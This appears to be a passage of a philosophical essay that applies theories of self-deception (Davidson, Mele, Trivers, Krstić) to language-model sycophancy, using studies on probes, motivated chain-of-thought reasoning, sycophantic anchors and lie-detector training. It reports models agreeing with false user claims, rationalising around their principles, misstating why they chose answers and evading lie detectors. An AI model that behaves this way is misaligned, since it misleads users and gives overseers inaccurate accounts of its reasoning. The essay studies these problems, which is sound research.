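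A model would be more like the official if its early steps disappeared. Suppose the chat software deletes the reasoning after each reply. When the model begins its next reply, it has access to its endorsement of Sydney but not to its remark about Canberra. An AI agent that keeps notes between sessions could do what Ike did, by writing a note it knows to be false and relying on it later. However, the model's parameters would still store the right answer, so it would have a better chance than Ike of noticing the mistake. Neither deleted reasoning nor false notes could explain why a model agrees about Sydney immediately, in its first reply.

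### Division of the mind

Davidson instead divides the mind at a single moment. His example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor has been discouraging. Although Carlos knows the examiner and trusts his own charm, he is aware that the evidence as a whole points to failure. The thought of failing again is painful, so he has a motive to make himself expect to pass. He dwells on the encouraging facts, pushes the discouraging ones into the background, and comes to believe that he will pass.

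Carlos normally follows the rule of believing whatever his total evidence best supports. His wish to avoid pain causes him to suspend this rule, but it isn't a reason to think that the rule is wrong or that he will pass. Davidson thinks this kind of irrationality arises when one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. He describes the result as a boundary in the mind between the rule and the belief that Carlos will pass. In extreme cases, the belief that Carlos will fail is also on the rule's side of the boundary, but it still makes him keep reassuring himself.

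Davidson's boundaries can be temporary. They are a way of describing irrationality coherently, and a person could not find them by introspection. The two sides also overlap almost completely, since Carlos needs the same knowledge of driving tests whether he believes that he will pass or that he will fail.

Other philosophers divide the mind more deeply. David Pears makes the deceiving part a separate centre of agency, and Amélie Rorty describes fairly independent sub-agents with their own beliefs, desires and intentions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson firmly rejects multiple agents and speaks only of a mind that is "not wholly integrated". A sub-agent could solve the dynamic paradox by carrying out a strategy that the rest of the mind knows nothing about. But as the sub-agent becomes more like a person, the case looks less like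 self-deception and more like one person deceiving another.

In a model, the boundary might fall between early and late layers, since a user's opinion made no visible difference in the early layers of Wang and colleagues' Llama model. But a trace of "Canberra" that later layers overwrite isn't a belief in the working sense, because it doesn't guide anything the model says or does. Davidson's account would apply only if the information about Canberra survived and kept having effects. In his strongest case, the true belief sustains the false one, as Carlos's fear of failing sustains his optimism. If a researcher removed the information about Canberra from such a model, its belief about Sydney should weaken. That result would be odd in a model that had merely accepted the user's word.

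The boundary might instead fall between what the model learned in its initial training and the assistant character that post-training shaped. This boundary couldn't be permanent, because the same character names Canberra when the question is neutral. It would have to appear when the user mentions Sydney, which Davidson's view allows. Davidson also lets the territories overlap, which suits a model that uses the same parameters for all its answers.

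Yet this may not be *self*-deception. When a novelist who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital writes a character who thinks it is Sydney, neither of them holds both beliefs. Mele has a similar doubt about multiple personality, where it is unclear whether people deceive themselves or one personality deceives another. Pears's or Rorty's view would also require part of the network to have its own aims and some way of managing what the character believes, which is much more than a trained tendency to agree with users.

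### Selectivity, tension and responsibility

Defenders of the traditional view accept these complications because they think simpler accounts leave out something important. Bermúdez (2017), in *Self-deception and Selectivity*, points out that we often want something to be true very badly without becoming at all biased about whether it is. So desire alone can't explain why self-deception happens in one case and not in another. He argues that the person must also intend to acquire the belief.

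Mele replies with the example of Don, who has convinced himself that a journal was wrong to reject his article. Earlier, Don had wanted just as much to believe that the article was ready to submit, but he kept revising it. If he formed an intention to deceive himself only on the later occasion, something about that occasion must explain why, and Mele sees no reason why it couldn't have biased Don directly. Marko Jurjako similarly objects that intentionalists have to explain why a desire leads to an intention only in some cases. Bermúdez answers that intentions can come from how people see their situation, without any deliberation. A husband might see believing in his wife's fidelity as an act of loyalty, and form the intention for that reason.

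Models are selective too, since they give in to users on some questions and not on others. But we would expect this from post-training alone, because the same push towards agreement has a much larger effect on questions where the model was already fairly likely to agree. Bermúdez's argument therefore has less force for models than for people.

The argument from tension starts with behaviour that doesn't fit what a person says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student, Ellen, who insists that she is doing well in biology. She never looks at her test results, hurries away when her teacher approaches, and ignores an email with the subject line "your class performance". Her behaviour suggests that she knows she isn't doing well. Mele and others think that a suspicion would be enough to explain it. Ellen could believe that she is doing well but avoid the email because she thinks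 there is a serious chance that she isn't.

Experiments have run into the same difficulty. Mele discusses one from 1984, in which George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told one group that high tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, told another that low tolerance was, and repeated the test. Considerable evidence suggested that participants tried to shift their results in the healthy direction, but most denied it. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many believed they hadn't tried but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that they tried and that many of the denials were sincere. But he can explain the shift by their wish for good news and their belief about what would count as good news, without adding a hidden belief about what they were doing. Likewise, when a model picks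 the option marked with a star and gives some other reason, we can explain its choice without supposing that it secretly knows about the star's influence.

A model's words and actions could conflict, as Ellen's do. It might agree that Australia's capital is Sydney, but search for flights to Canberra when the user asks it to book a trip to the national parliament. The search would be good evidence that the model believes the capital is Canberra. It would not show that the model also believes its false statement, because a liar might do the same.

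The argument from responsibility is that we blame self-deceivers, which makes sense if they deceive themselves on purpose. Davidson considers a columnist's claim that Ronald Reagan lied to himself about trading arms for hostages. If Reagan changed his own belief so that he could later mislead investigators sincerely, Davidson thinks he had little excuse. It would be like lying to a messenger so that the messenger sincerely repeats the falsehood, with Reagan's future self as the messenger. Mele's side can answer that we also blame people for biases they could have resisted. The argument also gives us little reason to attribute an intention to a language model unless we already hold the model responsible.

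### Whose intention it would be

A company could use a model as such a messenger by training it to believe a falsehood about one of the company's products, so that the model would repeat it sincerely to customers. The company, not the model, would then intend to deceive.

In an example of Davidson's, he grows a beautiful flower because he wants you to come into his garden, and you come in because you want to look at it. His wish caused yours, but it wasn't your reason for anything, and you may not have known about it. Neither of you is irrational, because the cause and the effect are in different minds. A trainer's wish that a model should agree with users is likewise outside the model. For the intention to be the model's own, training would have to produce a state inside it that aims at the false belief and finds means to bring it about, which a fixed habit of agreeing does not do.

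In most cases there is no such intention to borrow anyway. OpenAI, for instance, didn't set out to make GPT-4o believe its users' mistakes.

Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, argues that deception doesn't require an intention. On his view, something is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, so self-deception can be unintended without being an accident. A mechanism in a model might have this function if training had favoured it because it misled the model. But ordinary ratings reward an insincere "Sydney" as much as a sincere one, so training on them might favour misleading the user, but misleading the model would earn no extra reward.

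Davidson would probably have objected at an earlier step in the argument. He thought that if we know only a computer's program, we can say that strategies are represented in it, but not that the computer has them. To say that it has them, we would also need to see how it interacts with a world it shares with us.

### Why sincerity might help a deceiver

The biologist Robert Trivers suggests that natural selection might have favoured self-deception because, as animals became better at spotting deceit, successful deceivers needed to hide it better. Under his theory, described in Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, liars can give themselves away through nervousness, the effort to suppress it, and the mental work of keeping a false story straight. People who believe what they say have none of these problems. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers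 (2011) add that self-deceivers may face milder retribution if others discover the deception. They suggest that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because some mental processes, such as conscious and unconscious memory, are separate from each other.

Mele objects that Trivers's theory doesn't need the hidden true belief. Trivers had adopted a two-belief definition from the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, who tested it by measuring people's bodily reactions to recordings of their own voices. If an unconscious belief can produce bodily reactions, it can also give a deceiver away. Someone who had lost the true belief would be harder to catch. Trivers could reply that keeping the true belief is worth some risk of being caught if the person can still act on it, for example by avoiding a fight he loudly claims he would win.

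The human evidence for the theory is mixed at best. Critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point to data suggesting that people who deceive themselves a lot are seen as less trustworthy. People are also poor at detecting lies, so liars have less need to deceive themselves to avoid being caught. And self-deceivers often don't deceive anyone else.

A model that produces text has no bodily signs of lying, such as sweaty palms, to hide. If raters judge only its answers, believing its own falsehoods brings it no obvious advantage, except perhaps in long conversations, where a lying model might contradict itself. Training would be closer to the situation Trivers describes if developers rewarded convincing falsehoods but penalised those that came with internal signs of deception. His theory would then predict false answers whose internal signs increasingly resembled those of honest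 ones. On the two-belief version, the model would also keep the true belief wherever it still needed it. For example, a model rewarded both for agreeing with users about Australia's capital and for booking the right flights might keep the belief that the capital is Canberra and use it for bookings. Mele's objection suggests that if nothing in training rewarded accuracy about the capital, the true belief would be useless and might disappear.

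Cundy and Gleave (2025) report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with lie detectors produced honesty in some conditions and undetected deception in others. Because a model can lie without being detected, failing to detect a lie is not evidence that the model was sincere.

### What would make the false answer sincere

A liar and a self-deceiver with two conflicting beliefs both know the truth, so finding a true belief doesn't distinguish them. Evidence for self-deception has to show that the false claim also works as a belief. After agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model should sometimes rely on that claim where pretending would gain it nothing, perhaps in a search the user will never see. Its belief that the capital is Canberra would also have to guide something else it does in the same conversation. Otherwise the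 model might have changed its mind.

Meeting both conditions isn't easy. The more often the model acts on Canberra, the less reason there is to say it believes Sydney, and vice versa. Davidson accepts this limit. We identify a belief partly by its logical connections to other beliefs, so the more of those connections break down, the less clear it is what someone believes.

Some philosophers think self-deception does not require two conflicting beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández think that a self-deceiver can believe only the unwelcome truth while mistakenly thinking that he believes the opposite. He is then sincere, because he says what he thinks he believes. A model could be in a similar state if it believed that Canberra is the capital of Australia but represented itself as believing that Sydney is, and answered on that basis.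 A researcher would have to find this self-representation and show that it affects the answer. Critics doubt that someone who still believes the truth has been deceived at all.

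## The case for motivated belief without a hidden truth

Mele thinks self-deceivers typically believe only the welcome falsehood. They want a claim to be true, handle the evidence badly as a result, and end up sincerely mistaken. This deflationary account avoids both paradoxes, because they have no second belief to hide and no plan to keep secret. Funkhouser and Fernández, by contrast, think that a self-deceiver can believe only the unwelcome truth.

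### How a desire can bias a belief

Mele describes several ways that wanting something to be true can lead people to believe it, including by misreading evidence. Don thinks that the referees missed a crucial point, but a few weeks later, when he is more impartial, he sees that they were right. Sid is in love with his classmate Roz and treats evidence against his hope as support for it. When she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get.

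A desire can also direct attention, as when a woman's thoughts slide away from signs that her husband is having an affair. It can direct a search too, as when a historian who hopes Plato shared her view combs the texts for support, finds some obscure passages and overlooks plain evidence that he didn't.

None of these people first believes the truth and then tries to stop believing it. Mele points out that many biases occur without any desire. People give vivid facts too much weight, rely on examples that come easily to mind, and look for confirming cases more than disconfirming ones. A desire only has to trigger one of these biases, perhaps by making the welcome explanation the first to come to mind.

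Mele cites an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article didn't threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. In another study, Kunda described the danger as fairly modest, and women were equally convinced whether they consumed a lot of caffeine or a little. The threatened women may have looked harder for flaws in the article, or they may have read it less carefully. Neither explanation requires that they first found the article convincing and then talked themselves out of believing it.

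A model could plausibly do something similar. While checking a user's claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, it might find a page that calls Sydney a capital and take this as support, although "capital" there refers to the capital of New South Wales.

### Mele's conditions and the Canberra case

In 1997 Mele proposed four conditions for entering self-deception by acquiring a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two more, which he added in 2012 in response to critics:

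1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant, or seemingly relevant, data in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The data the person has at the time support the opposite claim better.
5. The person consciously believes at the time that there is a significant chance that the opposite claim is true.
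6. The belief results from "reflective, critical reasoning", and the person wrongly thinks that this reasoning was properly directed.

These conditions are jointly sufficient. Someone who meets all six is self-deceived, but someone who fails one of them may be self-deceived too.

**Falsehood.** Sydney isn't the capital, so the model meets this condition if it believes its answer and doesn't merely state it.

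**Biased treatment.** It is reasonable to call the treatment biased, because a bare opinion shouldn't outweigh everything the model has learned about Australia. It is much less clear whether the bias is *motivated*. If a model gave too much weight to any statement in its prompt, regardless of whom that pleased, its bias would be unmotivated.

If the model writes out its reasoning, a researcher can test whether a slanted sentence caused the answer by removing it and seeing whether the answer changes. If the model agrees without writing out any reasoning, the biased treatment must take place within its layers, and finding it would require intervening there.

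**The balance of evidence.** The model's data overwhelmingly favour Canberra if they include what it learned in training. If they include only the conversation, they favour Sydney, because the user's remark is the only evidence. The broader reading seems right, since we count what people remember as part of their evidence. Mele doesn't consider this condition necessary anyway, because a biased search can leave someone with evidence that favours the false claim.

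**Awareness of the risk.** It is unclear how to apply the word "consciously" to a language model. A weaker version of this condition would require the model to give Canberra a substantial probability and be able to report its doubt. The answer "Yes, the capital is Sydney" gives no sign of doubt.

Mele added the **reflective reasoning** condition to answer a case from the philosopher Richard Holton, in which someone readily admits that she ignores certain facts because they would undermine a belief she cherishes. She is wilfully ignorant but not deceived about how she came to her belief. A model that agrees immediately can't meet this condition, because it does no reflective reasoning. A model that reasons first might meet it, if it also has some view about the quality of its reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fernández worries that the condition is too demanding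 even for people, because it excludes self-deceivers who never reflect on their reasons.

A model that agrees in one line could therefore meet the original four conditions but not all six. It is doubtful whether the model believes its answer and whether anything motivates its bias.

### The cost of being wrong

Mele suggests that people also differ in how much they want to avoid a particular mistake, which would explain why strong desires often leave our beliefs unbiased. Don may have strongly wanted to avoid submitting his article too early, but he had much less reason to worry about wrongly blaming the referees.

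Mele later developed this idea using psychological theories on which people test hypotheses so as to avoid the errors that would cost them most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that exploited farmers produce it. A small calculation shows how this could affect him, although he need not carry it out. Let $q$ be the probability, on his evidence, that the farmers are exploited. Let $a$ be the cost to him of believing this wrongly, and $b$ the cost of wrongly believing that they are not. Accepting the bad news has the lower expected cost when $(1-q)a<qb$, which means

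$$q>\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If giving up the chocolate for nothing would be nine times as bad for Josh as eating it in error, he will need to be more than 90% sure that it is tainted. Suppose he now works for a fair-trade organisation and would lose his credibility by eating tainted chocolate. If this raises $b$, the harm of eating it in error, to equal $a$, the harm of giving it up for nothing, the threshold falls to 50%, even though he likes the chocolate as much as before.

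The same idea explains unwelcome beliefs. A jealous husband who dreads being made a fool of may find misplaced trust worse than misplaced suspicion, and so become convinced of an affair on thin evidence, although he doesn't want there to be one. This could also explain the Canberra case, where the model has no obvious stake in Sydney being the capital. It would be enough if training had made contradicting the user count as the worse mistake.

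On this account, a model should adopt a suggested answer more readily when it has weaker evidence for its own. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* compared six models on objective questions, with and without written reasoning, after a suggestion from either the user or an authority. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, models adopted a suggested wrong answer more often when their answer without the suggestion had been wrong than when it had been right. But this doesn't specifically support Mele's account, since a model that simply treated the suggestion as evidence would show the same pattern.

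Bermúdez adds that people sometimes remain unbiased even when the consequences favour bias. Mele and Funkhouser answer that nobody has a complete account of how beliefs form, so we shouldn't expect to predict every case.

### Acting on a motive without knowing it

Most participants in Quattrone and Tversky's cold-water experiment denied trying to shift their pain tolerance. On Mele's reading, they needn't have believed, at any level, that they were trying. He makes the same point with the example of a woman who enrols in law school because she thinks her parents would love her if she were a successful lawyer. She knows that she wants their love, but she believes that she is enrolling only because she wants to be a lawyer. Mele stipulates that she has no hidden belief about her real motive, so the example shows only that such a state is possible. Still, inferring a hidden belief from the experiment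 requires assuming that people always recognise at some level what is moving them, and Quattrone and Tversky don't defend that assumption.

They do offer a plausible explanation of the denials. Most people think pain thresholds are outside their control, so participants could reason that they couldn't have shifted theirs on purpose. Mele adds that the wish for good news may have brought this belief to mind and drawn attention away from signs of effort.

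Models that misstate why they chose an answer may be in a similar position. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, first without a hint and then with a hint towards one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer inserted as if the model had already given it, or a tag in the prompt's formatting. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option. For their probes, they kept only cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint.

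At the end of the reasoning, a probe identified the option the hint had favoured with more than 86% accuracy in the Qwen and Gemma models, compared with 20 or 25% for guessing. Accuracy was high even when the model had chosen a different option. So the activations carried information about the hint that the written reasoning left out. But the probe didn't test whether the model also represented the hint as the reason for its choice. A model could represent what the hint favours without representing its influence, just as the law student knows what she wants without knowing how it affects her. The model could then give a false explanation because it has learned what good explanations look like, without hiding the real one.

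### Slanted reasoning in chains of thought

We usually have to infer biased thinking in people from its results, but a model's chain of thought may show some of it directly. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) uses "motivated reasoning" for reasoning that works towards a desired conclusion, stressing what supports it and playing down what doesn't. The paper distinguishes this from unfaithful reasoning, which misreports how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought could accurately record biased thinking, and we would expect this on Mele's account.

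Howe and Carroll trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in five separate settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending the safer of two options, the riskier option, the earlier of two payoffs or the later payoff. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The researchers then tested it on about 60 new prompts per setting, together with a "constitution" that required the opposite behaviour.

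As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and reinterpreted it more. One argued that a racist essay would benefit society because it would make people angry and so lead to change. Another was supposed to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but recommended the immediate payoff because "I may not even need it in a year". A second language model rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average rating rose during training. When one of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand, the ratings matched the model's in 27 cases and were within one point in 46.

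Training the model in opposite directions slanted its reasoning in opposite directions, so the slant seems to come from the trained preference and not from the options themselves. But outside the harmful-request setting, the researchers prompted the model to give its preferred answer before going through the constitution, which encourages it to defend that answer. When they removed this step, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment only once.

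The experiment also differs considerably from the Canberra case. The models made recommendations, so the only false belief they could have acquired was something like "this recommendation fits my principles". The ratings measure how slanted the text is, not whether the model believes it. Howe and Carroll allow that a model could sincerely believe its own distorted reasoning, but they didn't test this.

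### When agreement sets in

If slanted reasoning causes the false belief, the model shouldn't be fully committed to the answer before it starts to reason. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that a probe could partly predict, before the model had written anything, whether a run would switch to the hinted answer, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82.

They also tracked how accurately a probe could recover the hinted option as the reasoning progressed. In one example, where Qwen's hint was an expert's opinion, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start, fell close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to work on the question for a while and then return to the hint. But the dip doesn't show that the model lost the information, because later tokens can still draw on earlier ones.

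Their label "motivated" is also too strong for what the experiment shows, because they apply it whenever the answer changed to match the hint. An expert's opinion is a reason to change one's mind, and some of the switches were corrections, since the hints pointed to every option in turn. The researchers also did not test whether the features their probes used cause the switch.

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied only wrong suggestions, using four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. He kept science questions that a model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. A wrong suggestion alone didn't reliably produce agreement, so he placed each question at the end of a longer conversation in which the user expressed uncertainty or described a personal stake.

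To find where a model committed itself, he cut its reasoning off after each sentence and had the model complete it 20 times. If $A_k$ is the share of correct answers when the model continues after sentence $k$, the importance of that sentence is

$$\text{Imp}(s_k)=A_{k-1}-A_k$$

Suppose 16 of 20 completions are correct before a sentence and 5 of 20 after it. The sentence's importance is 0.55, above Duszenko's threshold of 0.5, so it counts as a "sycophantic anchor". In one conversation, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation were the typical events at plate boundaries. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Then it wrote a sentence citing the destroyed village as a reason to lean towards the user's answer. If the reported values are natural logarithms, the odds went from about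 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to 11 to 1 against it.

In the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic chains of thought contained at least one such sentence, most commonly 5 to 15% of the way through. Across the four models, linear probes predicted agreement with 55 to 68% accuracy at the end of the prompt and 73 to 78% at the anchor, compared with 50% for guessing. Duszenko concludes that the prompt doesn't determine whether the model will agree. That seems right, but in two of the models the accuracy at the end of the prompt was 67 or 68%, well above chance. Together with Mirtaheri and Belkin's results, this suggests that the prompt makes agreement more likely and that the reasoning often determines whether the model agrees.

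*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* supports this account. In three open models, the last layer already leaned towards the suggested answer before the model had written anything, and the lean then grew, shrank or reversed during the reasoning. The researchers grouped the cases by final answer, so the lean in each group was bound to end up matching that answer, but how it changed along the way is still informative.

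The same study gives reasons to be cautious about applying Mele's account. On objective questions, the most common flaw in sycophantic reasoning was inconsistency. The reasoning supported a different answer, or none, but the model still concluded with the user's. Slanted treatment of evidence can't have produced those answers, so these cases fail Mele's causal condition and look more like lying or a lapse. One-sided argument fits his account much better, but it was typical of subjective questions, where there may be no false belief to acquire.

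Reasoning also reduced agreement more often than it increased it. On questions the models had originally answered correctly, Qwen 2.5 adopted the user's wrong answer 38% of the time without written reasoning and 8% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8% to 17% with written reasoning.

### Behaviour whose function is to mislead

For some philosophers, a biased mistake isn't enough for deception. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, points out that someone who tells you that Sydney is the capital of Australia because he believes it has misled you by mistake, not deceived you. On Mele's account, he argues, Sid merely makes the same kind of mistake about Roz. Krstić's own definition excludes mistakes without requiring an intention. A person deceives himself about a claim when:

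- he does something because of a desire, emotion or interest, or as part of a strategy that need not be conscious;
- the function of doing this in the context is to mislead;
- as a result, he is misled about the claim.

The function of a behaviour is the effect for which natural selection "or some comparable selection process" recently favoured it. Some female fireflies copy the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. The female does not need to know why the males come for the function of her signal to be to mislead them. Similarly, a man who blames his boss for his own failures may notice that this calms him without realising that it does so by misleading him.

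The hard part is identifying functions. Krstić counts Sid as a self-deceiver after all, because he thinks the function of rationalising is to mislead. He considers this fairly uncontroversial, but leaves a general method for identifying functions to other work.

Post-training could plausibly count as a comparable selection process, since it makes some behaviours more common because of their results. A behaviour's function would then depend on why raters rewarded it. If they reward wrong answers because the arguments convince them, training selects those arguments because they mislead people. If they reward agreement because they find it supportive, its function would be to please them, since it would earn the same reward even if they knew it was false.

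Ordinary training gives a model no extra reward for misleading itself, but Krstić's account of self-deception doesn't require such a reward. In his view, behaviour that has the function of misleading can be self-deceptive even if it isn't directed at oneself. A man who blames his boss, for example, can mislead himself as well as his colleagues. A model might learn to write slanted arguments because they convince raters, and then come to believe a false claim because its own reasoning contains such an argument. That would be self-deception on Krstić's account. To show that this happens, a researcher would have to establish why training favoured the arguments and that they changed what the model believes.

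### Whether a trained tendency works like a desire

Both accounts give motivation an important role, and it isn't obvious that a language model has any. If every tendency a model acquires in training counts as a desire, even a habit of choosing option A would make its reasoning motivated, and there would be no difference between motivated and unmotivated bias.

Thormann's "g-desires" suggest a better standard, since they combine with information instead of triggering a fixed response. Howe and Carroll's models come fairly close to meeting it, because they were more adaptable than a fixed reflex would be. On new prompts, they reached the outcome that training had favoured by finding a convenient reading of whatever principle conflicted with it.

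The case that a model wants approval is weaker. A model with such a desire should become less agreeable when a user clearly wants correction, or when someone else will judge the answer. If it agreed regardless, we would have little reason to say it wanted approval.

Even if a model wants approval, that desire would give it a reason to *say* that the capital is Sydney, but not to believe it, because ratings reward an insincere answer as much as a sincere one. Written reasoning may partly explain how the model could come to believe it. When training rewards an answer, it can also reinforce the reasoning that came before it, including any slanted steps that made the answer more likely. This doesn't explain belief in a model that agrees immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

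Porcher (2012), in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, raises a different objection. He gives the example of wanting his paper to be accepted. That desire alone wouldn't make him avoid evidence that it will be rejected. He would also need to represent rejection as at least possible, or he would have nothing to avoid. Mele answers such objections by saying that a desire can trigger biases without any awareness of where the evidence points. Porcher replies that this doesn't explain why people actively avoid particular evidence. He argues that the mind must contain some information about the threat, though it needn't be a belief.

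A model could easily meet Porcher's requirement, because its parameters store information about Canberra. But if he is right, finding a truth signal while a model agrees that Sydney is the capital would not refute the motivated-belief account. The signal might be a sub-doxastic state (one that falls short of belief) that helps to trigger the bias.

### Self-deception or delusion

Critics such as Robert Audi and Tamar Gendler complain that Mele has described self-delusion rather than self-deception. His self-deceivers seem to believe the falsehood wholeheartedly, whereas real ones show signs of knowing better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist invented by Rorty. She ignores symptoms in herself that any medical student would recognise, and says she isn't ill. Yet she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters to distant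 relatives.

Mele again appeals to suspicion, saying that Androvna believes she doesn't have cancer but also believes there is a significant chance that she does. Kevin Lynch, who also defends this approach, responds to the complaint with one of his own, that people who know the truth are hardly deceived.

Porcher doubts that suspicion can fully explain Androvna's behavior. If suspicion is a belief about the chance of cancer, he thinks the clearest reading is that her confidence in her health varies but stays above 50%. He argues that her will and her letters suggest it sometimes falls below that. The will is weak evidence for this, since a 20% chance of dying is a good reason to make one. The letters are harder to explain if her confidence stays above 50%, because they hint at farewells and urge people to visit soon.

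If a model completely accepted for the length of a conversation that Sydney is Australia's capital, it would show no sign of conflict and would have what the critics call a delusion. If it still gave Canberra a 30% chance, it might agree with the user but look up where the national parliament is before booking a flight there, and suspicion would be enough to explain the check. If it repeatedly booked flights to Canberra without checking, suspicion would not be enough to explain its behavior, and we would have good reason to think that it still believed the truth.

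## The case for ordinary revision on weak evidence

If a model completely accepts that Sydney is Australia's capital, it may simply have revised its answer on weak evidence. Language models constantly change their answers because of what they read during a conversation, and they usually should. When a document says that a shop has moved, an assistant should give the new address, even if it learned the old one in training. In their study of in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy comes from this same process, when a model gives too much weight to what the user says.

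On this view, the model doesn't need to want anything, so its bias needn't meet Mele's condition about motivation. It also doesn't need to keep believing that the capital is Canberra. It makes the same kind of mistake as a tourist who has a correct map but trusts a stranger's confident directions instead.

Whether a revision is reasonable depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer is true. A model that trusts a misprint in an encyclopedia hasn't reasoned badly. We need some idea of how much support a user's opinion provides when it is given without reasons before we can call the model's response to it excessive.

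### How far a user's word should move a model

Bayes' rule gives the ideal answer when the relevant probabilities are known. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the capital is Canberra and gives the remaining 5% to Sydney. A user who is right about such questions 80% of the time says that it is Sydney. Assume that the user is equally reliable whichever city is the capital, that users who get it wrong always name the other city, and that the user's mistakes are independent of the model's. The user would then say "Sydney" 80% of the time if Sydney were the capital and 20% of the time if Canberra were. The new odds are

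$$\frac{P(\text{Canberra}\mid\text{user says Sydney})}{P(\text{Sydney}\mid\text{user says Sydney})}=\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=4.75$$

The model's confidence in Canberra should fall from 95% (odds of 19:1) to about 83% (4.75:1), so it should still answer "Canberra". It should switch only if the user is right more than 95% of the time.

If the model moves further than this, we can work out how reliable the user would have to be to justify the change:

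| Confidence in Canberra after the remark | Accuracy the user would need |
|---|---|
| 83% | 80% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 30% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 99.4% |

The result depends on how often mistaken users pick Sydney. If they chose evenly among the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would rarely pick it by accident, so the same remark would be stronger evidence and the model's confidence should fall to about 61%. But Sydney is a very common mistake, so the first calculation is probably closer. A model that starts out 99.9% sure should fall only to about 99.6%.

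We rarely know how reliable a user is. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get around part of this problem by using a model's own stated probabilities. They ask how likely an outcome $X$ is, and how likely a piece of evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true and if it were false. From these answers they calculate how likely the model should think $X$ is, given $E$:

$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

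They then ask the model for this probability directly, and ask again after adding someone's opinion that $X$ is true. The questions are about how conversations will end and whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable. All six models changed their answers more when the opinion was the user's than when it came from a named third party. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of the third party multiplied the odds of $X$ by about 1.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by about 3.2 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

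The user's opinion generally made a model's error larger if the model had already moved too far in response to $E$, and generally made it smaller, though only by accident, if the model hadn't moved far enough. However, the formula leaves out the opinion, so this measure treats every opinion as worthless. We can't use it to work out how much weight to give a user who is right 80% of the time.

Models depart from Bayes' rule in other ways too. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview tend to stick to their first answers, but also give too much weight to advice that contradicts those answers compared with advice that agrees. That would help explain why the same model can seem both stubborn and easily swayed.

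### The same claim from different sources

If models treat a user's remark as evidence, they should also respond to the same claim from other people, and respond more when the source is better. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, and on Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the suggestion plausible, they chose the wrong option that another model scored highest.

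The sentence might be "I believe the answer is B", or it might attribute the answer to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent experts. The models followed wrong claims from all of these sources, but they followed the apparently credible sources far more often than the user. They also adopted an answer more often when the prompt described its source as right 90% of the time rather than 50% or 20%.

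Answers from a lookup tool were especially influential. When the user reported that a tool had returned an answer, most models followed it nearly as often as when they had called the tool themselves. So they seem to have responded mainly to the strength of a lookup result as evidence, and only partly to how it reached them.

The researchers also had the user and another source endorse different wrong answers in the same prompt, then swapped the two answers. When the models changed their answers, they adopted the more trustworthy source's answer more often than the user's, frequently by a large margin. If sycophancy were the main cause of these changes, we would expect the reverse.

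Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, report a similar pattern in four smaller open models. After a model answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note supporting the right answer. On average, every model corrected itself less often when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. Qwen3 8B's correction rate, for example, fell from 54% to 40%.

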